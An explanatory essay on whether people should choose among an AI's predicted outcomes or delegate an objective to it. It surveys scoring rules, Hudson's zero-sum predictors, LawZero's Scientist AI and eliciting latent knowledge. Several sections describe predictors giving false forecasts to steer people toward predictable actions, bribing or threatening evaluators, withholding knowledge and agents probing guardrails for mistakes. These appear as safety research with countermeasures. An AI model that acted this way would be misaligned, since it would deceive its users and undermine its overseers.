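# Choosing among an AI's predicted outcomes versus giving it an objective to optimize

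## The two designs and the argument between them

People can use a capable AI system in two ways to make a decision. Under the choice design, the system forecasts the outcome of each available action, and a person reads the forecasts and picks an action. Under the delegation design, a person writes down what counts as a good result, and the system picks the action that scores best by that standard. Both arrangements are older than computers. An investor can study a broker's projections and choose a fund, or give the broker a written mandate and let the broker trade.

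Researchers in AI safety compare the two designs because a mistake in either can do more harm when the system is very capable. Someone choosing among predicted outcomes may misread a forecast and approve a plan they would have hated had they understood it, while a carelessly written objective may lead the system to produce exactly what the objective rewards rather than what its writer wanted. Researchers disagree about which mistake is more likely and which one a powerful search makes worse.

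### Who does what

| Step | Choice design | Delegation design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone draws up a menu, the set of options that the person will see | A person writes an objective, a rule that scores outcomes |
| 2 | The AI forecasts an outcome distribution for each option | The AI searches the possible actions and forecasts an outcome distribution for each |
| 3 | The person compares the distributions by their own values | The AI works out the average score of each action |
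| 4 | The person picks | The AI picks |

An outcome distribution, which decision theorists also call a lottery, is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The AI supplies these probabilities in both designs, so bad forecasts harm both. The person supplies the values in both, but at different times and in different forms. An objective has to rate outcomes in advance, including ones its author never thought of. A person who chooses among distributions never has to state a rule, but has to compare several whole distributions for each decision.

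Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, formalizes the choice design. One or more predictors, which are AI systems that forecast but do not act, give conditional forecasts, reporting the probability of every outcome for each action the person could take. The person then chooses an action by applying a decision rule to the whole set of forecasts. Hudson assumes only that the person can rank any two distributions over outcomes and that these rankings are never circular.

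The delegation design also has formal versions, including *Choice via AI* (2026), which treats the AI as a function that returns a recommendation for every menu but may misread which menu its user faces. Three failures can then occur separately: the AI may recommend something unavailable, recommend something the user does not prefer, or make recommendations that contradict one another across menus.

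The two designs are hardest to keep apart when there are many actions to search. A person can list three options, but the AI has to narrow down a million, and unless the person guides the narrowing, the AI needs some criterion for it, which amounts to a small objective. Hudson proposes a way for the person to guide the search without writing an objective. The person splits the actions into two halves and asks what would follow from committing to each half and then continuing the same way within it. The person keeps the better half and repeats the process until one action is left. The number of comparisons grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions, so about twenty are enough for a million actions, provided the predictions are honest.

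### A city chooses a water plan

Suppose a city must choose among three plans for its water supply. The figures measure value, including everything the city cares about, so an increase from 70 to 80 is worth as much as an increase from 60 to 70.

| Plan | Outcome distribution | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 for certain | 50 |
| B | 70 with probability 0.9, −20 with probability 0.1 | 61 |
| C | 80 with probability 0.999, −30,000 with probability 0.001 | 49.92 |

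Under the choice design, the AI gives the council the middle column, and the council votes. Under the delegation design, the council writes an objective, such as "get the highest average value in these units", and the AI returns Plan B.

Plan C has the best likely result of the three plans but the worst average, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 30,000 units lowers its expected gain from almost 80 units to about 50. A council that overlooks that small chance compares C's likely gain of 80 with the other plans' 70 and 50, and votes for C. This is an evaluation error, a gap between how good an option looks to people and how good it is by their own values. A council that instead gives the AI the objective of finding "the highest most likely benefit" also ends up with C. This is a specification error, a gap between what the written objective rewards and what the people who wrote it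 want. In both cases, the city gets about 11 units less on average than it would with Plan B.

### Why a flawless chooser gets the same plan from both

In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem that shows what the two designs have in common. It applies to anyone who ranks lotteries in a way that meets four conditions, or axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) states them formally. In plain words, they are:

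- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the chooser prefers one or finds them equally good. "I cannot compare them" is not an allowed answer.
- Transitivity: a chooser who ranks B at least as high as A, and A at least as high as C, also ranks B at least as high as C.
- Continuity: when one lottery lies between a better and a worse one, some mixture of the better and the worse is exactly as good as the one between. No outcome is so terrible that the slightest risk of it outweighs everything else.
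- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two the chooser prefers.

Whoever satisfies all four behaves as if maximizing expected utility. There is a utility function u, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is, and the chooser always ranks lotteries by the average of those numbers weighted by probability:

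EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperature on different scales.

The usual proof shows how to construct the utility function, and the water plans can illustrate it. The best outcome, 80, gets a utility of 1, and the worst, −30,000, gets a utility of 0. The utility of any other outcome is the probability p at which the chooser finds it exactly as good as a gamble with chance p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. Continuity guarantees that such a p exists. For a city whose values match the units in the table, the certain 50 of Plan A has a utility of 30,050/30,080, or about 0.999003. Plan C is itself a gamble between the two extremes, with p equal to 0.999, so A beats C by less than three parts in a million. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a consistent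 chooser has a utility function, but writing it down is a separate task, and a council is unlikely to arrive at a figure like 0.999003 by introspection.

Given the same forecasts and plans, a chooser of this kind ends up with plan B under both designs. Under the choice design, they rank the lotteries by expected utility, as they rank everything. Under the delegation design, they write out their utility function and the AI maximizes its average. For such a chooser, the designs differ only because of human error, the effort required of the human, or the way someone searches the options. The menu makes no difference as long as the best plan is on it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out, in setting up its model, that an expected-utility maximizer follows a fixed ranking whatever else is on offer. The paper describes expected-utility maximization as the standard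 assumption about instrumental rationality in the machine learning and AI safety literature.

The assumption is standard but disputed, and the disputes affect the two designs unequally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists infinite or unbounded value, goods that people cannot measure against each other, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk as challenges to the theory. A city that thought no benefit was worth any risk of the disaster in Plan C would violate continuity. A city that cared about the worst case beyond its effect on the average would typically violate independence. Both cities could still use Hudson's version of the choice design, which needs only completeness and transitivity. But no ordinary utility function would reproduce their choices, so they could delegate only with an objective that scores whole distributions of outcomes instead of averaging the scores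 of individual outcomes.

Failures of completeness, which may be the most common kind, hurt both designs. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) starts from the observation that most real choices involve competing utility functions. A council may want both cheap water and a river with fish in it. The paper models the council's comparison of two plans as noisy, and the noise increases as the two utility functions disagree more about the gap between the plans, so the council may give different answers if asked twice. The paper also mentions evidence that people often first discard the options that are worse by every standard they hold, then choose among the rest by some secondary criterion, often with some randomness. A forecast can help with the first step, but at the second there may be no settled preference for a vote to express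 or an objective to record.

### Tool AI and the genie with a preview

The argument between the two designs is older than the current generation of AI. Holden Karnofsky made an early case for something close to the choice design in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He was then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and was explaining why it would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

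One of Karnofsky's objections was to delegation itself. Even if the institute built a superhuman AI with a utility function meant to be in harmony with human wishes, and a hundred of the best-qualified people had checked the argument for its safety, Karnofsky put the chance of catastrophe above 90%, while conceding that there was no tight argument for the figure. The values, their formal statement, or the AI's picture of the world might be wrong, and nobody could correct the error after switching the system on. Karnofsky wrote that complex plans usually fail when they have no feedback loops.

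Karnofsky called the alternative "tool AI" and gave Google Maps as an example. The software considers several routes, scores them on things like distance and traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change a setting and look at another. He wrote the contrast as two short programs, which both begin by calculating which action would maximize some parameter P, given the data available. The agent then executes that action, while the tool gives the user a summary of the calculation that covers the action, its likely intermediate results, and other actions that also score well on P.

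Tool AI ranks the options by P, an objective that somebody wrote, before the user sees any of them, so it is not a pure form of the choice design. The user does gain a chance to review the options before anything happens.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a similar check on a more active machine. *Superintelligence 15*, part of a reading group's guide to the book, summarizes the relevant chapter. Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of machine: oracles only answer questions, genies carry out a high-level command and then wait for the next, and sovereigns act on their own in pursuit of long-range aims. A genie or a sovereign might have a preview function that describes what it is going to do before it acts. The person then gives the machine an objective, as in delegation, and judges its forecast, as in the choice design.

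The guide also questions how useful a preview is. The future is large, so the genie has to summarize it, and the details that would ruin a plan are probably subtle. A person will notice them only if the genie points them out. To do that, the genie must know that a detail might matter to the person while being unsure whether it does. If the genie is wrong about the person's values and does not know where, the preview may look fine. The guide adds that somebody has to be present to give consent, and that a system that stops to explain each decision could be too slow to compete with one that does not.

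### Hudson and Oesterheld

The current form of the argument comes from research on AI systems as predictors. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) proposed treating large language models as predictive models of the world and conditioning them carefully to get useful work from them. They asked what it would take to do this safely without a solution to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows about the causes of the visible evidence when that evidence would mislead a person.

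Two members of that group, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, then posted a scheme for obtaining honest conditional forecasts by making two predictors compete in a zero-sum game. Caspar Oesterheld, who had worked with Vincent Conitzer on rewarding a single expert for good decisions, replied by proposing a simpler design and asking what the competition added. In his design, one AI recommends an action and is rewarded in proportion to how well things turn out, while a second AI forecasts the action's result and is rewarded for accuracy.

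Hudson answered that his scheme with Treutlein doesn't need a utility function. If people could specify the right one, he argued, they could skip the predictors and train an AI to maximize it. Oesterheld disputed that his own method needed one in advance, because the person only has to say how good the actual outcome was after it occurs. Hudson's chooser has to judge beforehand which of a whole set of distributions is best, and Oesterheld objected that in realistic settings those distributions are "huge objects". Hudson's paper also objects to rewards based on judging the outcome afterwards, because the outcome may change what the person values or their ability to report it honestly.

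The rest of the dispute depends on Hudson's next claim, that having a person choose while aware of the distribution each action brings about is "much safer" than in effect letting a specified utility function choose. Hudson's reason was the size of the distributions, which Oesterheld had complained about. Because they are so large, a person choosing among them "isn't pushing in any particular direction" that would make bad outcomes easy to overlook, whereas choosing by a written utility function does push in such a direction. Hudson's claim assumes that the problem of eliciting latent knowledge has been solved, so that the forecasts mean what they appear to mean.

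Oesterheld replied that a person can choose from reported distributions just as well under his scoring method as under Hudson's, so the supposed advantage is no reason to prefer competition between predictors. He also argued that none of these methods keeps human values out of the predictors' incentives. If the options are chocolate ice cream, strawberry ice cream and mud, for example, a predictor will expect nobody to choose mud, and so will put little effort into forecasting what eating it would be like.

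The second answer objected to the choice design itself. An AI rewarded according to how a person rates a distribution has an incentive to find actions whose distributions look good, whether or not they are good. People reason badly about risk, in systematic ways that a predictor could exploit. Oesterheld therefore expected people to judge single outcomes much better than full distributions, and predictors to have more to gain from deceiving a person who judges distributions.

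The two roughly agree, at least, on how hard distributions are to read. Hudson wrote in a later comment that evaluating a distribution over a double-digit number of outcomes "already starts posing problems", and that sometimes a high single-digit number is enough to cause them. To address this, Hudson suggested a kind of debate in which AI systems take turns grouping the outcomes into clusters. The goal is to find the fewest clusters for which further splitting would not change the person's mind.

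## How an AI can be made to forecast each option honestly

A council that picks a water plan from a table of forecasts will eventually learn whether the forecast for that plan was good, but not whether the others were, because nobody builds those plans. Similarly, developers who train a predictor by comparing its forecasts with what happened can grade only the forecasts for actions people took. The ungraded forecasts still influence which actions people take, so a predictor can raise its score by making a good but unpredictable option look bad, which leads people to choose one that is easier to predict.

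### Why accuracy can reward a false forecast

Asking for a single forecast of what will happen, instead of one for each action, does not avoid the problem, because people react to forecasts and their reactions change the outcome. Hudson mentions inflation forecasts that change what consumers buy and crime forecasts that change where the police go. Researchers call this performative prediction.

The conference version of Hudson's paper describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk of dying without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. No forecast for these patients can be correct, because any forecast above 70% lowers their risk to 20% and any other forecast leaves it at 90%. A forecast of exactly 70% scores best because it is the closest a predictor can get to 90% without triggering the care.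 The most accurate predictor therefore leaves these patients without extra care and with a 90% risk of dying.

Asking for two forecasts, one assuming the hospital gives extra care and one assuming it doesn't, removes this kind of influence because each forecast takes the hospital's response as given. But the forecasts still influence which response the hospital chooses, and the usual ways of grading forecasts give the predictor a reason to exploit that.

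A common proper scoring rule is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to whatever happened. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. If an event has probability q and the predictor reports r, the expected score is

q ln r + (1 − q) ln(1 − r)

This expected score is highest when r equals q, so an honest report is best for any event that the report cannot affect. But more predictable events allow better scores. An honest forecast has an expected score of −0.69 for a coin toss and −0.06 for something 99% certain. Hudson notes that every strictly proper rule, under which only honesty earns the best expected score, gives better expected scores to more extreme distributions in this way.

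Suppose a person wants a project to succeed and can take one of two actions. Action 1 succeeds with probability 0.5 and action 2 with probability 0.2. The person takes whichever action has the better forecast.

| Reported chance for action 1 | Reported chance for action 2 | Action taken | Predictor's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (true) | 0.2 (true) | 1 | −0.69 |
| 0.1 (false) | 0.2 (true) | 2 | −0.50 |

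The predictor isn't penalized for the false report, because nobody takes action 1. Its forecast for action 2 is accurate, so its record shows no errors, even though the person's chance of success has dropped from 50% to 20%. The same problem arises in the hospital example. If the predictor forecasts honestly, the hospital provides the extra care and the predictor's expected score is −0.50. If the predictor instead reports that extra care is even deadlier than no care, the hospital withholds it, the risk of death stays at 90%, and the expected score rises to −0.33.

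This can happen even if developers don't intend it. A model might learn to search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Developers or markets might also keep whichever models have the best records, without asking how the models got them. Hudson adds that a model trained only on historical data, where its forecasts could change nothing, might still behave this way once people start acting on its forecasts.

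### Paying a single predictor

In 2010, Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule solves this problem for a single predictor if the person always takes the action with the best forecast. A rule is symmetric if swapping the labels "success" and "failure" does not change the scores. Symmetry is valuable because whoever sets the rule does not have to state which outcomes are better. Each of the two ways around the theorem gives up one of its conditions.

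Chen and colleagues (2011) gave up always taking the best action. In their scheme, the person chooses at random, giving every action some chance, and divides the predictor's score by the probability of the action that came up. Suppose the person takes action 1 with probability 0.9 and action 2 with probability 0.1. If S₁ and S₂ are the expected scores of the two forecasts, then the predictor expects

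0.9 × (S₁ / 0.9) + 0.1 × (S₂ / 0.1) = S₁ + S₂

The probabilities cancel, so the predictor gains nothing by shifting them and does best by being honest about both actions.

The method requires the person to sometimes take actions that look terrible. To keep a predictor honest about a plan that would poison the city, the council must be ready to carry out that plan if the draw selects it. Few councils could commit to this, and if the predictor predicts that they will back out, it can forecast disaster for any action without risk of the forecast being tested. Hudson also points out that people may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose, and that making dangerous actions less likely does not help much, because the method then needs more training data.

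Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) gave up symmetry instead. Under their decision scoring rules, the predictor recommends an action and receives a reward proportional to the value of the outcome. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, recommending action 1 earns 0.5 on average and recommending action 2 earns 0.2, so the predictor no longer gains by recommending the action whose outcome is easier to predict. This kind of reward can get a single predictor to reveal the best action and its expected value, but in general not the full distribution of outcomes, which a person in the choice design wants to read.

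Somebody also has to put a value on the outcome. Oesterheld points out that people need only judge the one outcome that occurs, which is a good answer to the worry about writing down values in advance. But Hudson objects that a capable AI would then have a reason to bribe or threaten people into giving a good report, and a bribe would target that single judgment. Oesterheld also observed that a predictor with no idea of what the person values would have to be honest about every action, since the person might choose any of them. However, a very capable predictor would probably have some idea of those values.

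### Two predictors in competition

Hudson's own solution keeps both of the conditions that the others gave up. The person always takes the best action, and nobody has to put a value on outcomes. Instead, Hudson adds a second predictor and grades each one by how much it outperforms the other. With two predictors, the first one's score is

S₁ = s(p₁, q) − s(p₂, q)

Here, s is an ordinary proper scoring rule such as the log score, p₁ and p₂ are the two forecasts for the action taken, and q is the true distribution of its outcomes. With more predictors, each predictor's score is its own s minus the average s of the others. The scores always sum to zero. If the person switches to an action whose outcome is easier to predict, prediction becomes easier for both predictors, and the difference between their scores stays the same.

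The person also needs a rule for which forecast to believe when the predictors disagree. In Hudson's main theorem, the person believes the more favorable forecast for each action. The two actions from before show what happens when predictors misreport under this rule.

| Reports | Action taken | Expected score of predictor 1 | Expected score of predictor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 1 | 0 | 0 |
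| Predictor 1 reports 0.1 for action 1 | 1 | −0.51 | 0.51 |
| Both report 0.1 for action 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Predictor 1 reports 0.9 for action 2 | 2 | −1.36 | 1.36 |

If only one predictor understates how well action 1 will turn out, the person believes the other predictor and takes action 1 anyway, so the false forecast loses. If both understate it, they tie, but either could gain 0.51 by switching to the truth, so the arrangement is unstable. Overstating how well action 2 will turn out leads the person to take it, and the result exposes the exaggeration.

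The general proof follows the same lines. An honest predictor never expects a score below zero, since no forecast beats the truth under a proper scoring rule. In an equilibrium, no predictor can gain by changing only its own report, so each must expect at least zero. Because the scores sum to zero, each must then expect exactly zero. Hudson shows that if the reports overstate how good a bad action is or understate how good the best one is, some predictor could expect more than zero by switching to the truth, so those reports are not an equilibrium. In every equilibrium, the person takes the best action and has an honest forecast for it. Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only zero-sum scoring achieves this, so developers are unlikely to get the right incentives by accident.

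The guarantee is weaker for actions nobody takes. A predictor has no reason to misreport them, but usually no reason to be accurate either. Large errors are risky, because a rival can exaggerate the action's merits just enough to get the person to take it, and then win by having made the smaller error. Hudson offers two ways to strengthen the guarantee. The first is for the person to always take an action on which the predictors disagree, if there is one. This makes honesty about every action strictly best, but the slightest noise in the forecasts makes the person choose more or less at random. The second, more practical way is to randomize, as Chen and colleagues do, but only among actions the person finds acceptable. The predictors then have to be honest about all of those actions, and nobody has to risk a catastrophe.

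The scheme's main weakness is that its proofs assume all the predictors share the same beliefs. Suppose predictor 2 knows nothing and reports 0.5 for everything, and the person averages the two forecasts, which Hudson shows works with two equally informed predictors if the person's preferences satisfy the independence axiom. If predictor 1 is honest, the person takes action 1 and both predictors score 0. If predictor 1 falsely reports 0.1 for action 1, the averages are 0.30 for action 1 and 0.35 for action 2. The person then takes action 2, which predictor 1 knows more about than its rival, and predictor 1's expected score rises to 0.19. Competition therefore removes the reward for steering people toward predictable actions, but a predictor can still gain by steering them toward actions it understands better than its rival does.

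The obvious remedy is to use two copies of one model. Hudson tested this in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network supplied the true probabilities, and a simulated person with random preferences usually took the actions with the highest expected utility. Hudson deliberately let the training process account for each forecast's effect on the person's decision, so that manipulation would appear if training rewarded it.

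With ordinary accuracy training, the model became very accurate about the actions that the simulated person took, but its accuracy across all eight actions rose briefly and then fell sharply. Its errors reinforced one another, because the worse its forecast for an action was, the more it gained by keeping the person away from that action. The person's utility stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy and the person's utility kept rising.

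In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Zero-sum training between two slightly different forecasts from the same model undid the manipulation faster than removing the reward for it, and left the person better off. The results held when Hudson changed the scoring rule, the number of competing forecasts and the way the person combined them. The scheme therefore still seems to work when copies disagree slightly. Hudson did not test predictors with substantially different information, or any model large enough to have learned about people.

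### A predictor with nothing to gain

Hudson's predictors still earn rewards that depend on what happens after they make a forecast. The nonprofit LawZero, whose scientific director is the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, proposes to remove such rewards. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design called the Scientist AI Predictor, which takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030, with a probability of 0.05.

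Developers would train the Predictor on a fixed set of past data to match the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from combining some starting assumptions with the data by the rules of probability. No part of the training may reward the model for the effects of its answers, a requirement Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance. This also rules out choosing between two versions of the model by checking which was more accurate after release. Developers can add what happened after release to the data for a later model, but only as ordinary records.

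Bengio said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that earlier researchers had expected to train such oracles by rewarding good predictions. A system trained that way could gain by misleading people now if that brought it more computing power or made the world easier to predict later.

Most training data is human writing, and a model that imitates it may also learn to flatter, deceive or protect itself. In the second part of the design, the developers would therefore label each record as either a fact, such as a measurement or a proved theorem, or a "communication act", which records only that somebody made a claim. If many people write that the Earth is flat, the Predictor has to explain why they wrote it, and their false belief may explain it better than a flat Earth would. Training also forces the model to assign a probability to the claim itself, so users can ask how likely the claim is to be true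 rather than what a person would say.

The choice design is attractive because the Predictor's target is the same whichever action people take. A council could ask for the probability of each outcome under each water plan, and training would not favor a false answer about the plans the council rejects. This makes the answers honest in Bengio and colleagues' sense, meaning calibrated and not strategic. They can still be wrong if the data are poor or the computation is insufficient.

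Forecasts can still influence events after release, so the design includes a layer of ordinary, auditable software around the Predictor. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio gave the example of asking a trusted AI who will win an election. If voters follow its forecast, either answer could turn out to be correct. The software queries the Predictor about what would happen if a particular answer were released, then uses written criteria to choose among the answers that would remain correct after release.

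The same layer contains a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the software asks the Predictor how likely some specified harm would be if it released the answer, and how likely if it withheld it. The guardrail compares the two using log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and blocks the answer if

log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld ≥ α

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this estimate would lead to harm, so the user gets no prediction. If the risk without an answer were 1%, releasing the estimate would raise the log-odds of harm by about 3.7. Bengio thinks society should set the threshold α by deciding how much risk to accept for each kind of harm.

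The guardrail adds a small written objective to the choice design, because someone has to define harm. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a definition able to withstand strong optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that theirs can be imperfect because it only affects which answers the guardrail blocks, and training never optimizes for it.

### How much the safety proof covers

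A training method that does not reward manipulation might still produce a manipulative model by chance. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, even with the guardrail in place, would raise the risk of the specified harm above a set limit. Their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces one:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous models in any group when randomly initialized models are grouped by how far their answers are from the target overall. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

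The argument for a small R is that serious harm would usually take many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users by sending each of them 100 critical messages. The Predictor would have to misclassify all 10,000 messages as safe. If 1% of models made each error, and the errors were independent, the share of models making all 10,000 errors would be 10 to the power of −20,000. Bengio and colleagues call the 1% illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. The figure shouldn't be applied to a real system, because a single flaw in how a model interprets friendly-sounding messages could cause thousands of the errors at once.

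The argument for a small C is that training gives no signal pointing toward dangerous models. This is plausible, but the theorem assumes a limit on C rather than deriving one from consequence-invariance, and given that assumption, the proof takes only a few lines. Nobody can directly compute C or R. Researchers could show that a claimed value of R is too low by finding many dangerous models at the same level of error, but failing to find them would not prove that R is small.

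The theorem also does not cover several dangers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, hostile inputs, groups of interacting Predictors and the safety of larger agents built on top of the Predictor. The paper measures risk by the ideal posterior, so the theorem offers no protection against hazards that the training data do not reveal. The paper also describes what data labeling must achieve but does not give a finished method. In the interview 80,000 Hours recorded in April 2026, Bengio said that the guarantees require training a model from scratch. Adapting an existing model would be cheaper and might improve its honesty, but the guarantees would no longer apply.

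Critics of an earlier version questioned whether predictors and agents are as distinct as LawZero suggests. In an online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and colleagues, one commenter pointed out that an AI that only grades chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as somebody plays the moves it grades highest. Another replied that powerful agents are worrying because training selects their outputs for the results they bring about, whereas an oracle's answers depend on what is true and stay the same however people plan to respond to them. A third asked what happens when people use the oracle in the most obvious way, for example by asking what code to put in a robot and then installing it.

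The reply about selection defends the Predictor itself well, but the question about the robot is more relevant to the choice design, where someone acts on the forecasts every time. If a person or a program searches through millions of actions for the one with the best forecast, the search selects for results even though the Predictor does not. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, another response to the earlier paper, similarly argues that if the system were asked how to cure cancer, it might list steps that include building an agent to do it. The guardrail would have to catch this. Bengio said in the interview that an agent trained separately could learn to find the guardrail's mistakes. He said developers should therefore train both together so that the agent avoids cases where the guardrail is unsure.

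### What an honest forecast can leave out

Even an honest forecast may mislead people if it describes the wrong things. Suppose the water forecasts cover only next year's readings from the city's contamination sensors, and under one plan a contractor will install those sensors upstream of a leaking pipe. The AI correctly predicts clean readings, so the council approves the plan. The AI may have worked out that the water will be dirty, but nobody asked it about anything except the readings.

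Paul Christiano and colleagues named this problem eliciting latent knowledge in 2021. They imagined a model trained to predict what cameras and other sensors will show. If somebody can tamper with the cameras, a correct prediction of the images may not reveal what will happen in front of the cameras. The model may need to represent the tampering internally to predict the images, and the difficulty is getting it to report the tampering.

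Training the model to answer direct questions, such as "is the water clean?", does not obviously help. People can grade its answers only where they can check the truth themselves. There, a model that learned to report what a person would conclude from the evidence would get the same grades as one that reported its own best estimate of the truth. The two would give different answers only in the cases that matter, where the evidence misleads people.

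Scoring rules cannot solve this problem, because they grade forecasts against what people observe. If two competing predictors both expect clean readings, they will both report them and tie. Hudson's case for the choice design depends on someone solving this problem separately.

Bengio and colleagues claim a partial solution. Their Predictor explains its data using hidden facts stated in ordinary language, and it assigns probabilities to these statements as it does to any others. A user can therefore ask whether the water is clean, rather than whether the sensors will report that it is. The explanations also contribute to the forecast during training, so a plausible explanation that does not support the conclusion should make the forecast less accurate. Bengio argues in the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that such a system may withhold knowledge but will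 not lie.

Withheld knowledge can harm a person choosing between plans as much as a lie can. Bengio and colleagues concede that a network could hold beliefs that it cannot express in words and that never appear in its explanations. They answer that this hidden knowledge could cause serious harm only by producing a consistent pattern of false safety estimates, which is improbable according to their theorem. This limits deliberate deception if the theorem's assumptions hold, but it doesn't help when the council fails to ask about the pipe.

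### How accurate AI forecasters are

By late 2026, the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people on the kinds of questions used in forecasting tournaments. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions that the platform Metaculus ran from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been similarly small in spring 2026, but it was 20 points in spring 2025. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and machines (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026). No AI had won it before.

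These results show that AI systems can forecast well when every question gets an answer and the forecasts have little effect on events. The choice design requires harder forecasts, because the council wants to know what each of several plans would do but will find out about only one. A tournament can include conditional questions, but it must cancel those whose condition is never met. A predictor could therefore have an excellent tournament record and still bias its forecasts for the plans it expects people to reject. A good average score also reveals little about how accurately a predictor forecasts very rare events.

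Novel actions are harder still to forecast, even for an honest predictor. The Scientist AI design assumes that the same mechanisms produce past and future events, which is reasonable for physics but less certain for a policy that no city has tried. Past data can also mislead a predictor about what actions cause. Hospitals give extra care to their sickest patients, so the records may show more deaths among those who received it, and a predictor that learned only this association would advise against the care. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that without causal assumptions or experiments, no amount of such data can settle which explanation is right. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, since causes come before their effects and people are usually right when they write about causes.

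Bengio said in the 80,000 Hours interview that the Predictor can learn from records of what any person or machine did and what followed. It can also estimate which new experiment would be most informative, while the guardrail rules out harmful ones. For frequent, reversible decisions, such experiments could also help keep forecasts honest. If a hospital chose at random between two acceptable treatments, it would learn what each one does and could check the forecasts for both, so its predictor would have to be honest about both. This check isn't available to a city that builds one reservoir every fifty years.

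## How well people compare probability distributions

Even when every forecast is honest and complete, someone still has to compare them. Economists have studied how well people do this with lotteries over small sums of money, which are among the simplest outcome distributions. In one large experiment, subjects chose the wrong lottery about a quarter of the time, even though there was a correct answer and they could earn money by finding it.

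### How often people miss the better lottery

An ordinary choice rarely reveals whether someone made a mistake. A person who takes $40 instead of a 50% chance of $100 may have misjudged the gamble or may just dislike risk. *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity* (Enke and Shubatt, 2023) avoided this problem by asking people which lottery would pay the most on average if a computer ran it 100,000 times. Subjects earned a $10 bonus only for a correct answer, whatever the lotteries paid, so their taste for risk was irrelevant. The 1,148 subjects each answered 50 questions, drawn from 2,220 problems. Nearly all the problems had two options, with at most seven possible payouts each.

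The average error rate was 27%. Guessing between two options gives 50%, so subjects did about as well as if they had known the answer to slightly under half the problems and guessed the rest. Error rates for the middle half of the problems ranged from 14% to 38%. Subjects estimated their chance of being wrong at only 18% on average, although they were less confident about the problems that more people got wrong. These results include the 23% of subjects who admitted to using outside help on some questions.

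Enke and Shubatt assume that whatever makes it hard to find the lottery with the higher average payout also makes it hard to find the lottery one prefers, because both tasks require combining payouts with probabilities. They checked this by having 250 other people make ordinary choices between lotteries. These people were less certain that they had picked what they wanted in problems that were harder by Enke and Shubatt's measure, with a correlation of 0.49.

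### What makes a comparison hard

To build that measure, Enke and Shubatt started with 46 features of a problem, looked for the ones that best predicted errors, and reduced them to a short formula:

predicted error rate = 0.027 + 0.052 ln(1 + D) + 0.068N + 0.036M + 0.045K + 0.029L + 0.15C − 0.032G + 0.0014G²

- G is the gap between the two averages, in dollars.
- N is 0 if one lottery is at least as good as the other at every level, and 1 otherwise.
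- M and K are the logarithms of the typical payout size and of the number of outcomes, averaged over the two lotteries (with 1 added before taking each logarithm).
- L is the share of the lotteries with a possible loss, and C is the share with a probability that is itself uncertain.
- D is the "excess dissimilarity" of the two lotteries, which predicts errors better than anything else in the formula.

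To find D, line up each lottery's outcomes from worst to best and compare the two lotteries percentile by percentile. Adding up the differences gives the area between their cumulative distribution curves, F, which show the chance of getting any given amount or less. Then subtract the difference between the averages:

D = ∫ |F₁(x) − F₂(x)| dx − G

A lottery's advantage is its total lead over the other lottery, counting only the percentiles where it is ahead. D is twice the smaller of the two advantages, so it is zero when one lottery is never behind and large when each lottery is far ahead at some percentiles.

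For example, an 80% chance of $20 and a 70% chance of $21 both pay nothing in the worst 20% of cases. The first pays $20 more in the next 10%, which adds $2 to its average, and the second pays $1 more in the best 70%, which adds $0.70. D is 1.4, and most people can see that the first is better. If the second lottery is instead a 21% chance of $70, its average stays the same, but the first now pays $20 more in 59% of cases and the second pays $50 more in 21%, so D rises to 21. By the formula, this change alone adds about 12 percentage points to the error rate, while increasing the number of outcomes in both lotteries from two to seven adds only about 4.

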